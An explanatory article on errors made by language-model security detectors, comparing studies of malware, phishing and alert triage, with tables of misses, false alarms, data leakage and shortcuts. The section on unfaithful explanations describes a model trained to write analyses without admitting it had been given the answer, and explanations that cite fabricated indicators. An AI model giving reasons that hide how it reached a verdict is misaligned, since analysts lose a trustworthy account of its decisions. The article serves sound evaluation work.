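# Wrong, inconsistent and overconfident verdicts from language-model security detectors

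## What does a language-model security detector do, and what counts as a wrong verdict?

A language-model security detector uses a large language model to judge whether an artifact is malicious. The artifact may be a program file, a software package, an email, a web request, or an alert from another security tool. The detector usually returns a verdict, which is a label such as "benign" or "malicious", with a confidence number and a few sentences of reasons.

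Software has sorted hostile files and traffic from harmless ones for decades. Early tools compared files and traffic with hand-written signatures, and later ones learned statistical patterns from labelled examples, but a score alone gives an analyst little to check. Language models return prose along with the label, which is much of their appeal to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that handles an organisation's alerts. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) estimate that reviewing one alert takes about an hour. The SOC they worked with processes nearly a million events a quarter, too many for people to read. Triage means deciding which alerts to close, which to investigate and which to escalate.

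### One alert, from the sensor to the verdict

A July 2026 paper by Khanna and colleagues at CrowdStrike, a security company, describes a triage detector that they built and tested themselves. One of the test alerts concerns PowerPoint. A sensor on a Windows machine had reported process injection, in which an attacker forces hostile code into a running program so that the code acts under a trusted name.

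The model received a plain-text list of named fields, not PowerPoint itself or a copy of the machine's memory. The command line was `POWERPNT.EXE -Embedding`. The parent process, the program that had started PowerPoint, was `svchost.exe -k DcomLaunch -p`, a standard Windows service host. The file was common on this customer's machines and across all customers. The detection rule's overall accuracy and the share of its alerts that had turned out to be real threats were both listed as 0.0.

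The model receives the record with a prompt. CrowdStrike's final prompt gives the model a role (a security assistant named Charlotte AI), names the fields, asks for a verdict of true positive or false positive, and adds that no single field should decide the outcome. The model was a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B that the team had trained further on labelled alerts. It wrote that the alert was probably benign because Windows starts PowerPoint in this way when another program opens an embedded presentation, the file is common, and the rule has a poor track record. It then labelled the alert benign. A second model, the calibrator, read the record, the reasoning and the label, and returned a confidence of 0.99 that the verdict was correct. A score that high allows the system to close the alert before anyone has looked at it.

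"False positive" here describes the sensor's alert, which reported something benign as malicious. The detector's verdict on that alert was right, but it was based on circumstantial evidence. The launch chain, the file's popularity and the rule's history don't show what was in PowerPoint's memory, and they would look much the same if someone had injected code into a PowerPoint process that Windows had started normally.

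### Why the model sees text and not the program

An alert record is already text, but a program file is a long run of bytes, so the detector must first turn it into text short enough for the language model to process. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) does this for Windows and Linux programs. A parser extracts the headers, the imports (functions that the program borrows from the operating system and other libraries), the readable strings, the digital signature and any matches against known malware patterns. Fixed rules then trim the result into an evidence bundle, which is the model's only information about the file. A typical request was between 5,300 and 6,500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt offers four labels (benign, suspicious, malicious and unknown), warns the model not to treat one risky-looking import as proof, and allows "unknown" where the evidence is thin.

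Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, also gave some of their models decompiled code, an approximate reconstruction of the program's source. They included at most 16 functions per file because their main model accepts no more than 8,192 tokens. The model therefore receives only part of a large program, and its verdict depends partly on the rule used to select that part.

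Packing removes far more, because a packed program carries its real code in compressed or encrypted form and restores it in memory only when it runs. Tools that inspect the file without running it find the unpacking routine and random-looking data, so the real code never enters the bundle. Some legitimate software is also packed, including some programs in Choi's benign set, so packing alone is weak evidence that a program is malicious.

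Running the program under observation recovers some of what is missing. Choi ran each file for 60 seconds in a virtual machine, which captures only what the program does in that time and environment. Malware that waits longer, or that first looks for a particular victim, may show no malicious behavior. The added evidence had mixed effects in a test on 20 selected files, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and a variant of the detector that scores the model's individual claims by fixed rules. Alerts rose from five to all seven of the malicious Windows files but fell from six to five of the seven malicious Linux files. Twenty files are too few to show whether the added evidence helps.

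Tools can also fail, and the missing output can be mistaken for a sign that a file is harmless. Eleven malicious files in Choi's main test produced bundles so large (one was 25.2 megabytes) that none of six models returned a usable answer. Basciano and colleagues withheld a score from 1,001 test files with a missing tool record, so that a parser crash would not be mistaken for a clean result. A verdict can therefore be reasonable given the bundle and still be wrong about the program.

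### Three ways of reading an answer

The simplest way to get a verdict is to have the model write it. The detector asks the model for a label in a fixed format, and a few lines of code extract the label from the reply. Choi's detector works this way. The confidence score is then generated text too. The model produces "0.95" the same way it produces "malicious", and nothing ensures that the number reflects how often its past verdicts were correct.

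Underneath the written label lies a set of probabilities. Before a language model emits a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a detector can read off the values for the possible answers. Basciano and colleagues did this with two ordinary language models. They asked whether the program was malware, told the model to reply Yes or No, and computed

$$P(\text{malicious}) = \frac{\sum p(\text{Yes})}{\sum p(\text{Yes}) + \sum p(\text{No})}$$

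where the sums run over variants of each word in capitalisation and spacing. Suppose the variants of Yes hold 0.30 of the probability and those of No hold 0.10. The result is 0.75, and the remaining 0.60, spread over tokens that are neither answer, drops out.

This method stops working when the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. CrowdStrike's model has already written its conclusion by then, so the label token is close to certain whether the reasoning was good or bad. Khanna and colleagues describe the resulting probability as "pathologically overconfident". They therefore trained a separate calibrator, so the 0.99 on the PowerPoint alert came from a different model than the verdict did.

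The newest option is the decision model, which dates from September 2026, when the company TypeSafe AI released Jev and marketed it as a "System One" model. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines a decision model as one that reads a state (the text about the case), a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without generating text. The most probable option is the answer, and its probability is the confidence. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) lists the three kinds of question that Jev accepts: a choice among options, a score on an ordered scale, and the probability that a statement is true. For the PowerPoint alert, the record would be the state, and the question might be whether the alert is a real threat.

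Using a decision model differs little from reading plain token probabilities. Some decision models have a purpose-built output layer, but *SO-Arena* (2026) also counts ordinary language models as decision models when their token scores supply the distribution. Both kinds give a program a number that it can compare with a threshold, instead of prose.

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the launch post by TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026) claimed that Jev "can't" hallucinate. The claim is fair in the narrow sense that a model that writes nothing cannot invent a sentence. Jev can still misclassify, as Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* noted in the week after the launch. A model that outputs a well-formed probability distribution can also be systematically overconfident, and only a separate test against outcomes will show it, according to *System One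 Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026). Basciano and colleagues could not run that test for Jev on malware because TypeSafe's usage policy prohibits malware analysis, so they used a model named CLM-8B and ten open decision models instead.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A verdict counts as wrong when it disagrees with a reference label. CrowdStrike's labels came from people who had reviewed the alerts. Choi labelled each file by its source. The malicious files came from MalwareBazaar, a public malware repository, and the benign ones from vendor applications, open-source tools and Debian Linux packages. Either set of labels could contain errors. Choi's labels have no "suspicious" class, so Choi counts a verdict of "suspicious" or "malicious" as an alert, and "unknown" as an incorrect answer that raises no alert.

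On that basis Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Choi queried in July 2026, produced these counts on 597 Windows files:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious file | 298 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 300 |
| Benign file | 55 (false positives) | 242 (true negatives) | 297 |

Recall is the share of malicious files that raised an alert, 298 of 300 (99.3%). The false positive rate is the share of benign files that raised an alert, 55 of 297 (18.5%). Precision is the share of alerts that were right, 298 of 353 (84.4%). Unlike the other two, precision depends directly on the share of files that are malicious. That share was about half here, which is not typical of ordinary use.

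Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, doesn't show whether the errors were missed malicious files or false alarms. Given the same evidence on 597 files, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 540 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 544. DeepSeek raised no alert on 45 malicious files but gave only 7 false alarms, a pattern that suits someone who automatically deletes every flagged file. A team that has time to check false alarms but can't risk missing an intrusion would prefer Gemini's pattern.

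CrowdStrike reports precision for each label separately, because closing an alert and escalating one are different decisions. Benign precision is the share of alerts labelled benign that were benign. The SOC's analysts were comfortable with automatic closing at 98% benign precision. The detector met that figure on the data the team used to set its thresholds, but on the final week of test data, benign precision in the high-confidence group was 90.8%. About nine in every hundred alerts it would have closed were malicious. The PowerPoint alert was in the high-confidence group, and the detector labelled it correctly.

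### Four faults that go by the name of hallucination

People use "hallucination" to mean a wrong verdict, a verdict that changes when the artifact has not, an untrue reason for a verdict, or unfounded confidence. Each of these needs a different check and can occur without the others.

CLM-8B is a good example of a detector whose main fault is wrong verdicts. Asked only whether a program was malware, it caught 8.82% of the malware in the test by Basciano and colleagues, at a threshold that flagged about 1% of benign files. It gave no explanations that could also be false. When the team restarted the server and asked again about 1,831 files, no verdict changed, though a smaller test in the same study found changes in 0.55% of repeats. After the team rescaled its probabilities, they differed from the observed frequencies by less than five percentage points on average. Because its verdicts rarely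 changed, asking the same question twice would have exposed almost none of its errors.

A flip, a change of verdict on the same artifact, can be harmless. Choi ran GLM-5.2 ten times on each of 29 Linux files. The label changed at least once on five of them, all malicious, but the decision to alert or not never changed. A malicious file labeled "suspicious" in some runs and "malicious" in others correctly triggers an alert every time. If the label changes between "benign" and "malicious", one of the verdicts must be wrong, and a SOC that runs the detector only once will not know that it could have given the other verdict.

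A verdict can be correct even when the reason given for it is false. Suppose CrowdStrike's model had labelled the PowerPoint alert benign because the file carried a valid Microsoft signature. The label would still be right, but the prompt documents no field for a signature, so the model would have reported a fabricated indicator, a sign that the evidence does not contain. Fabricated indicators are usually signs of attack, but inventing a sign of safety is the same fault. Decision models can make this error without generating text. When Basciano and colleagues tested CLM-8B on randomly chosen items that were absent from a file's evidence, it classified them as present 10.63% of the time.

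A model's explanation can also cite real fields that had no bearing on the label. Choi warns that a plausible rationale does not establish how the model decided, and CrowdStrike's training method illustrates the problem. For alerts that the model got wrong, the team gave it the correct answer, told it to write an analysis without admitting that it knew the answer, and kept the analyses that read as if the model had worked independently. A later stage of training rewarded the model for giving the right label in the right format, regardless of whether its reasoning was true.

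Unjustified confidence is the hardest of these to spot, because no single verdict can reveal it. Suppose a detector is right on 85 of every 100 alerts and reports 0.99 confidence on all of them. Each verdict is probably correct, may never change, and may come with true reasons, but the 0.99 doesn't help find the 15 that are wrong. Lower scores can be just as uninformative. When Khanna and colleagues used an untrained model to judge their classifier's answers, its scores clustered near 0.73, and no benign alerts reached the threshold for automatic closing. With a trained calibrator and the same classifier, 64.8% of them did.

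## How often are the verdicts wrong, and in which direction?

In published tests, language models miss anywhere from under 1% to over two-thirds of attacks, and the share of benign artifacts they flag varies almost as widely. Much of this variation depends on what the model is judging. Models do well on program files. On sandbox reports, software packages and emails, they catch most attacks but flag too many harmless items. On security alerts, several models dismiss about half of the real attacks as benign.

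### Program files

Choi's malware test gave all six models the same evidence bundles for 1,195 Windows and Linux programs in July and August 2026, so their results can be compared directly. The table below counts a malicious file as missed whenever it raised no alert, even if the cause was a failed request.

| Model | Windows malware missed (of 300) | Benign Windows files flagged (of 297) | Linux malware missed (of 298) | Benign Linux files flagged (of 300) |
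|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 (0.7%) | 55 (18.5%) | 15 (5.0%) | 10 (3.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 (15.0%) | 7 (2.4%) | 80 (26.8%) | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25 (8.3%) | 3 (1.0%) | 22 (7.4%) | 0 |
| Gemma4-31B | 70 (23.3%) | 5 (1.7%) | 42 (14.1%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14 (4.7%) | 31 (10.4%) | 121 (40.6%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 (3.3%) | 1 (0.3%) | 31 (10.4%) | 0 |

On Windows files, GLM-5.2 flagged 1.0% of the benign programs and missed 25 malicious files, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 18.5% and missed two. Qwen3.5-397B did better than GLM on both measures and Gemma4-31B did worse on both, so the models differ in how well they separate malware from harmless software as well as in how readily they raise an alert.

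All six models erred towards calling Linux files benign. Together they missed malware in 311 of 1,788 verdicts on malicious files and raised false alarms in 13 of 1,800 verdicts on benign ones. GPT-OSS-20B missed 4.7% of the Windows malware and 40.6% of the Linux malware, so a detector's record on one kind of file is a poor guide to its record on another. All the benign Linux files came from Debian packages, which may have made them unusually easy to recognise.

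Models missed some malicious files because they returned no usable answer, not because they misjudged them. Qwen3.5-397B missed 41 malicious files, including the eleven whose bundles no model could handle, and it returned no usable answer for at least 38 of the 41. When it did answer, it was wrong on 4 of 1,154 files. An operator would still get no alert for the malware in the failed cases, but most of the fixes would be to the software around the model.

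These results are good, but the test was fairly easy. Choi notes that the benign set only partly covers administrative tools and potentially unwanted programs, which detectors tend to confuse with malware. A small classifier that used only five simple file properties, such as size and signature status, also did slightly better on the Windows files than the six models did on average.

### Behavior reports, packages and emails

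In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview logs of what programs did in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records new processes, file changes and edits to system settings. They drew 500 logs of malicious programs and 500 of benign ones at random from a collection of Windows programs, most of them from 2019 and 2020. They first removed other tools' verdicts and detections, so the logs showed only the programs' behavior.

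Gemini detected 481 of the 500 malicious programs (96.2%), classified 16 as benign and returned an error on three. Saul and colleagues traced the errors to blocks on prohibited content. Gemini misclassified 44 of the 500 benign programs as malware, a false positive rate of 8.8%. Saul and colleagues consider that rate too high for practical use because most files in a real feed are benign.

Results for software packages are similar. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on packages from PyPI, the public repository for Python software, using five prompt styles and up to three randomness settings. Their collection holds 4,070 packages, but they tested the models on one file from each of only 103 packages, 10 malicious and 93 benign. Recall fell below 50% in only 1.6% of the combinations of model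 and settings. Precision fell below 50% in 51% of them, so in about half of the combinations most of the flagged files were benign.

With so few malicious files, a detector's precision drops below half once it flags 11 of the 93 benign ones, even if it catches every malicious file. So the 51% figure doesn't mean that half of the set-ups flagged nearly everything, although some did. The models varied widely. GPT-4.1, a proprietary model, made very few mistakes under any prompt. The other 12 were open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters.

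*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) tested version 1.13 of the decision model Jev on 1,500 labelled emails from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle. The reported percentages imply that Jev missed 15 of the 740 phishing emails (2.0%) and wrongly flagged 290 of the 760 legitimate ones (38.2%). Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick classified the same emails, and none beat Jev on accuracy, precision or recall.

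However, none of the four models saw the body of an email. Each received only the sender's address, the subject line, the length, a count of spelling errors, an urgency score, and whether the message had a link or an attachment. Many legitimate invoices and password resets have links and urgent subject lines, so these fields do little to distinguish them from malicious emails. The 38.2% is probably a poor guide to how Jev would perform with the full text.

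### Security alerts

Errors on alerts are mostly in the opposite direction. Khanna and colleagues took five models they had not trained for the task and tested them on 1,000 of the human-labelled Windows alerts in their test data.

| Model | Accuracy | Malicious alerts called benign | Benign alerts called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 65.8% | 32.8% | 36.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 62.1% | 49.7% | 19.4% |
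| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.8% | 68.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 49.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | 53.0% | 2.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, 66.6%, but caught only 47.0% of the malicious alerts. The published figures imply that about 610 of the 1,000 alerts were malicious, so Opus missed roughly 320 of them and wrongly flagged about 11 benign alerts. Of the alerts it called benign, 46% were malicious. A program that labeled every alert malicious would have been about 61% accurate, better than Claude Haiku 4.5 and less than six points behind Opus.

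All three Claude models favoured "benign". Nemotron-3-Nano's errors were split almost evenly between the two directions, and its accuracy was about the same as Opus's, so a detector need not favour one verdict on these records. CrowdStrike ran the comparison on its own data to argue for training a specialised model, and its trained version of Nemotron-3-Nano reached 82.6% on the full test set.

### Why files are easier than alerts

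Choi tested no alerts, and Khanna and colleagues tested no files, so the explanation has to come from comparing the two designs.

The biggest difference is probably in how the cases were selected. A sensor raises an alert only when it finds something suspicious, so the easy benign cases never reach the model. The benign files in the malware test were not filtered this way, and the malicious files belonged to families that researchers had already named and shared. The model had to tell apart two groups that differed in many ways.

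It also received thousands of tokens from the program itself, sometimes including the publisher's name, whereas an alert record has only a short list of fields, some of which may be missing. The people who labelled the alerts may have had information that isn't in the record, since an analyst who spends an hour on an alert can look elsewhere on the machine.

Judging alerts also depends on local knowledge, as Khanna and colleagues found while preparing their prompt. With a hand-written prompt, the untrained Nemotron-3-Nano got 62.0% of the validation alerts right. An automated search then rewrote the prompt for accuracy alone, raising the score to about 87.5%. The winning prompt relied on numeric cut-offs, such as an instruction to answer "benign" whenever a file's prevalence score reached 70.

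The model hadn't changed, so the fields must have held enough information for most of these verdicts. The model lacked guidance on how to weigh them for this sensor and these customers. General training data is unlikely to contain the prevalence at which such an alert is usually harmless. The team still rejected the prompt because its cut-offs were brittle and led to explanations that were useless to analysts. The prompt they kept scored 72.0%.

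### What sets off a false alarm

Ryan and colleagues suggest that false alarms can arise when models react to familiar commands without working out what the code does. Their evidence comes from a second task, in which the 13 models had to identify which of 47 listed signs of attack appeared in each of 370 malicious packages. The models wrongly reported "install-time execution" 12,109 times and "payload dropper", code that fetches and plants malware, 10,554 times. About two-thirds of their reports of signs in the network category were wrong.

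Both signs are also common in code by honest developers. Python programs use `requests.get` to fetch data from the web, and `setup.py` is the standard name for a package's installation script. Attackers use both too, so they appear often in examples of malware. According to Ryan and colleagues, a model will often label a script that downloads a safe program as a payload dropper because of the network command alone.

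This would explain the false alarms on benign packages, but it's an interpretation of the errors that the team didn't test. Every package in the second task was malicious, so the counts cover misdescriptions of malware, not false alarms on safe code. A direct test would add a harmless download to a benign package and check whether the verdict changes.

A detector can identify a behavior correctly and still treat it as stronger evidence of malware than it is. In the *Trident* test, one of the benign programs that Gemini labelled as malware had changed Windows' internet proxy settings, which control whether web traffic passes through another computer. Gemini's output listed this change as one reason for the verdict. The program had a valid signature, and no scanner on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, had flagged it.

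Saul and colleagues turned that reason into a search rule and ran it on 7,006 benign programs. It matched 158 of them, or 2.3%. Changing the proxy settings is therefore unusual for a benign program, but how strongly it suggests malware depends on how much more often malware does it. If 2.3% of malware also changed them, the change would not be evidence of malware. A model that reads one report at a time has neither rate, only general information from its training about what attackers do.

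### How missing evidence leads to missed attacks

A detector that treats a lack of visible signs of attack as proof of safety will miss attacks. Choi measured how much verdicts depend on such signs by deleting the indicator fields, which the framework's fixed rules use, from the stored bundles of 182 files. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma4-31B and GLM-5.2 then judged the edited bundles. Recall fell by 10.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 14.6), although the programs themselves had not changed. Some of the lost alerts may have become "unknown" verdicts, but someone who watches only the alerts would miss those files too.

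Real malware often leaves little evidence even when nobody has edited the record. When Saul and colleagues examined malware that their behavior rules had missed, they found that most of the sandbox reports were nearly empty. Several of the programs had crashed, and malware authors also write programs that detect a sandbox and do nothing suspicious there. The rules label a program benign if nothing matches, so an empty report always produces a benign verdict. The rules made these errors, not Gemini, but a language model that reads the same empty report has no more evidence to use.

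An empty report should leave a detector about as suspicious as it was before. About 61% of CrowdStrike's 1,000 alerts were malicious, so that starting point was high. The prompt doesn't give that figure, although a record can include the past accuracy of the rule that fired. An attack that runs through a common Windows program can produce a record full of ordinary names and paths, much like that of the harmless PowerPoint alert. A model that treats ordinary-looking fields as proof of safety will dismiss such attacks and raise few false alarms, which is the pattern in the Claude results. This is only a plausible explanation, because Khanna and colleagues report the lean towards "benign" without explaining it.

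### Checking a suspicion before acting on it

The proxy example suggests counting how often a suspicious behavior occurs in benign programs before basing a verdict on it. Saul and colleagues built their system, Trident, around that idea. They gave Gemini the reports of 4,307 malicious programs from the first month of their data and asked it to identify the behaviors that set each one apart from benign software. For each behavior, Gemini wrote a rule in jq, a language for searching structured files, which produced 13,998 rules.

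The team then kept only the rules that ran without trouble, matched the malware they came from, and matched none of the 7,006 benign programs from the same month. The proxy rule matched 158 of those benign programs. About 38% of the rules failed, leaving 8,648, which the team grouped into 2,396 clusters because many described the same behavior. A program that matches no rule is labeled "benign", and one that matches more than six clusters is labeled "malicious". Gemini labels the cases in between based on the report.

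Trident adds a decision tree, a conventional machine-learning classifier trained on static features such as imports and byte patterns. Its final result is the majority verdict among the tree, the rules and Gemini. In the table, Gemini's figures come from the test on 1,000 reports, and the others are averages over all the months of data.

| Method | Malware missed | Benign programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
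| Gemini alone | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| Rules alone | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| Rules, with Gemini for uncertain cases | 6.4% | 0.24% |
| Decision tree alone | 6.4% | 0.10% |
| Trident | 3.6% | 0.03% |

Checking the rules removed most of the false alarms but caused a few more misses. The decision tree, which uses no language model, missed the same share of malware as the rules with Gemini and flagged fewer benign programs. But after about eight months, the tree's recall fell sharply as new malware appeared, while the rules' recall stayed fairly steady. Unlike the rules, the tree can judge a program whose sandbox report is empty, which helps explain why the two together did better than either alone.

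Passing a model's suspicions through fixed code isn't enough by itself. Choi tried a related design in which the model lists claims about a file, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and a formula converts the claims to points and adds them up. A claim about suspicious system functions at severity 4 adds 2.75 points (a weight of 2.2 times a multiplier of 1.25), and a claim about a trusted signature at severity 3 subtracts 1.5. The system raises an alert if the total reaches a threshold.

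Accuracy fell for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points on files where both methods gave a usable answer. The direction of the errors also changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 127 malicious Windows files, up from 2. Gemma4-31B missed 10, down from 70, but it flagged 82 benign files, up from 5. The same model with the same evidence can therefore err towards missing malware or towards flagging benign files, depending on how the surrounding software turns its output into a verdict.

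Choi fixed the weights in advance and fitted only the threshold, on 197 files, so the method had no step for removing types of claim that were common in benign software. Saul and colleagues tested each rule separately against thousands of benign programs. This difference is the most likely reason why their design reduced false alarms so sharply and Choi's didn't, though the two studies also used different models, evidence and files.

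## Do high benchmark scores come from samples the model has already seen?

Some high scores may come from samples the model has already seen, but how much this matters is largely unmeasured. Many of the test files had been public for years when the models came out, so a model could have learned the answers during training instead of working them out from the evidence, a problem known as data leakage. Scores are also inflated by near-copies, which let one program count many times, and by shortcuts, which are incidental differences between the malicious and benign collections. These two problems affect scores even when the model has never seen a sample, and researchers have found both to be large in malware data.

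### How a public sample reaches a model

A language model may well have been trained on descriptions of malicious programs, but it has probably never processed most of them as files, because language models learn mostly from text. Researchers post samples to public repositories such as MalwareBazaar, which lists a malware family name beside a file. Security companies publish write-ups that give a sample's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its bytes), the servers it contacts and the strings inside it. Malicious Python packages are themselves text, and code repositories contain copies of them.

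An evidence bundle can share text with malware write-ups that the model saw in training. If a write-up listed a server address, and that address appears among a program's strings, the model can answer "malicious" from the association alone. Such matching has some use, since antivirus signatures work in much the same way, but a score earned from it is a poor guide to how the detector will do on malware that nobody has written about yet.

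Even if developers exclude a benchmark from a model's training data, the model can still see samples from it. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. A model can also pick up test material by training on another model's outputs.

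### Leakage in 72 security papers

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers that use language models for security work or study the security of the models. The papers appeared at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, including data leakage and sensitivity to prompt wording, and found at least one pitfall in every paper.

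The review by Evertz and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, puts the share of papers with possible leakage at 57% in one place, but its itemised results give a higher figure of 47 papers, or 65.2%. Leakage affected all of the work in 15 of those papers and part of it in 5, and the reviewers judged it likely in the other 27. They use "likely" when, for example, the test data was online before the training cutoff of a model trained on web data. So for those 27 papers there is no direct evidence that a model had learned the test data. None of the review's six topic groups is malware, phishing or alert triage, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to those areas.

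The team also measured how leakage affects scores, using vulnerability detection (finding exploitable flaws in source code) rather than malware detection. They trained CodeT5+, a code model, on three public sets of vulnerable and safe functions, holding back a fifth of each set for testing. They then trained more versions, each with a larger share of the test functions mixed into the training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1) by 0.08 to 0.11.

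The gain grew almost linearly as more of the test set leaked, as it would if the detector had simply memorised the leaked samples. The arithmetic is simplest with accuracy. If a fifth of the test set had leaked, a detector that is right on 60% of unseen functions and on every memorised one would score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68%.

This was close to a worst case, though, because CodeT5+ was trained on the leaked functions ten times with the right answers attached. A general-purpose model's training data might include a malware write-up only once, among a vast amount of other text. Evertz and colleagues also looked for leakage in seven existing models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took 100 code changes from PrimeVul, one of the three vulnerability sets, gave each model the project's name, the change's identifier and the first half of the developer's description, and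 asked for the rest. They did the same with 100 functions. No model reproduced any of them, even when loose matches on the wording were accepted.

PrimeVul draws on well-known open-source projects, so leakage had seemed likely. The result suggests that judging leakage by dates alone can overstate it. The result may not hold for newer models, since larger ones can memorise more text word for word, as Al-Lawati and colleagues note.

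### Near-copies

Malware authors release many slightly different builds of the same program, so a large collection can contain far fewer distinct programs than files. BODMAS is a public set of 57,293 Windows malware files first seen between August 2019 and September 2020. Basciano and colleagues grouped its files by a hash of the sections that hold executable code and kept one file from each group, which removed 79.8% of the set and left 11,562 files.

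When a detector is trained on part of such a collection, copies leak test data directly into training, because one build ends up in the training set and its copy in the test set. Basciano and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of redundancy inflated one model's score for labelling malware behaviors by up to 35.6 points.

An off-the-shelf language model is not trained on the benchmark's training split, but copies of the same program in the test set can still distort its score, even if the model has never seen any of the files. Suppose half of a 1,000-file test consists of builds of one easily recognised program. A detector that correctly classifies all of those builds and 60% of the other files will score 80%. If the repeated program is hard to classify, the score will be too low instead.

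Choi left near-copies in the malware test but grouped them using a fuzzy hash, which scores how similar two files are. The 1,195 files formed 1,001 clusters. Choi estimated the uncertainty in the accuracy comparison by resampling whole clusters instead of files. Copies can't have distorted those results nearly as much as they would in the raw BODMAS set.

Hashing the code sections groups only files whose code is identical. A single changed instruction puts a file in a new group, so some of the 11,562 remaining BODMAS files may still be close variants of one another.

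### Shortcuts

The malicious and benign files in a benchmark usually come from different sources, and traces of those sources can be enough to tell the two groups apart. In a pilot, Basciano and colleagues found that the year in a program's compilation timestamp separated malicious from benign files with an AUROC of 0.83. The name of the toolchain, the software used to build the program, reached 0.78 to 0.80 on its own. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

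The year a program was compiled separated the malware from the benign files because the two sets came from different sources, although it has nothing to do with whether a program steals passwords. The malware came from dated public collections, while the team gathered the benign files itself from Windows packages, installers and a Windows 10 image.

The team therefore removed timestamps, toolchain names, hashes and file names from the text that the models read, and rewrote other telltale details in the same way for both classes. In a test on development files, restoring some omitted fields that an attacker can control raised the AUROC of CLM-8B's single-question verdict by 0.097. In a trial run, the two classes still differed in length, with descriptions averaging 6,229 tokens for benign programs and 4,385 for malware.

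*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) points out that the Juliet Test Suite, a standard collection of more than 80,000 flawed code examples, puts the type of flaw in the file name. A model that receives the name can give the answer without analysing the code. Korda and Evron work for Knostic, which has its own vulnerability scanner, and they use the point to argue for testing that scanner on real projects instead.

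Choi used the small five-property classifier to check how well shortcuts alone could score on the malware test. The classifier used each file's processor architecture, its size, how random its bytes looked, whether it was packed and whether it was signed. It had no access to instructions, strings or imported functions. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of malicious files caught and the share of benign files correctly cleared.

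| Method | Windows files | Linux files |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture alone | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| All five properties | 93.6% | 88.8% |
| Six language models (mean) | 92.4% | 90.9% |

Architecture predicted malware so well because 88.3% of the programs built for 32-bit Windows were malicious, compared with 14.3% of the 64-bit ones. Outside this collection, a rule that treats every 32-bit program as malware would flag many harmless programs.

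The evidence suggests that the language models were not using the same shortcuts. The small classifier had learned from labelled files in the same collection, while the language models had no way to learn that 32-bit meant malicious there. Choi also picked out the 300 files on which the classifier was least confident. The classifier's accuracy fell from 91.2% overall to 71.0% on these files, while the six language models lost between 0.2 and 5.8 points.

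So the models probably weren't relying much on those five properties. They may have relied on others, because the bundles still contained product names, publishers and other strings that identify well-known software. If five shallow properties are nearly enough to solve a test, the test can't show that a model understands what a program does.

### A sixteen-point fall on newer malware

If a model does well because it has memorized old samples, it should do worse on new ones. Chawla and Prasad (2026) report a drop like this in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the decompiled code of Windows programs and asked whether each was malware. Accuracy was 80.1% on files from 2017 and 64.2% on files from 2025, but the two tests also differed in ways other than the age of the files.

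| | 2017 files | 2025 files |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 355, all backdoors | 120, from 49 families |
| Benign | 364, commonly uploaded software | 28, drivers and low-level utilities |
| Malware detected | 264 (74.4%) | 71 (59.2%) |
| Benign files flagged | 52 (14.3%) | 4 (14.3%) |
| Accuracy | 80.1% | 64.2% |

Gemini's accuracy fell partly because the newer set contains a larger share of malware, 81% compared with 49% in the older set. Gemini was worse on malware than on benign files in both sets. If its error rates had stayed as they were in 2017, the new mix alone would have lowered its accuracy to 76.5%. The remaining 12 points of the drop come from lower recall.

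Lower recall on the newer samples could mean that Gemini had learned about the 2017 samples, which came from the dataset of a published book. It could also mean that malware had changed. The older samples were all backdoors, programs that give an attacker remote access, while the most common family in the newer set was LummaStealer, which steals stored passwords and other data. A model might recognise one type of program more easily than another even if it had seen none of the samples before.

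Chawla and Prasad also trained XGBoost, a conventional classifier, on properties of the 2017 files. It was not trained on malware write-ups, yet its accuracy also fell, from 98.5% to a reported 74.3%. (The counts printed for XGBoost imply 87.8%, so two of them may have been swapped, but accuracy fell either way.) XGBoost had the advantage of training on files from the same 2017 collection, so its drop is only a rough guide to how much malware had changed.

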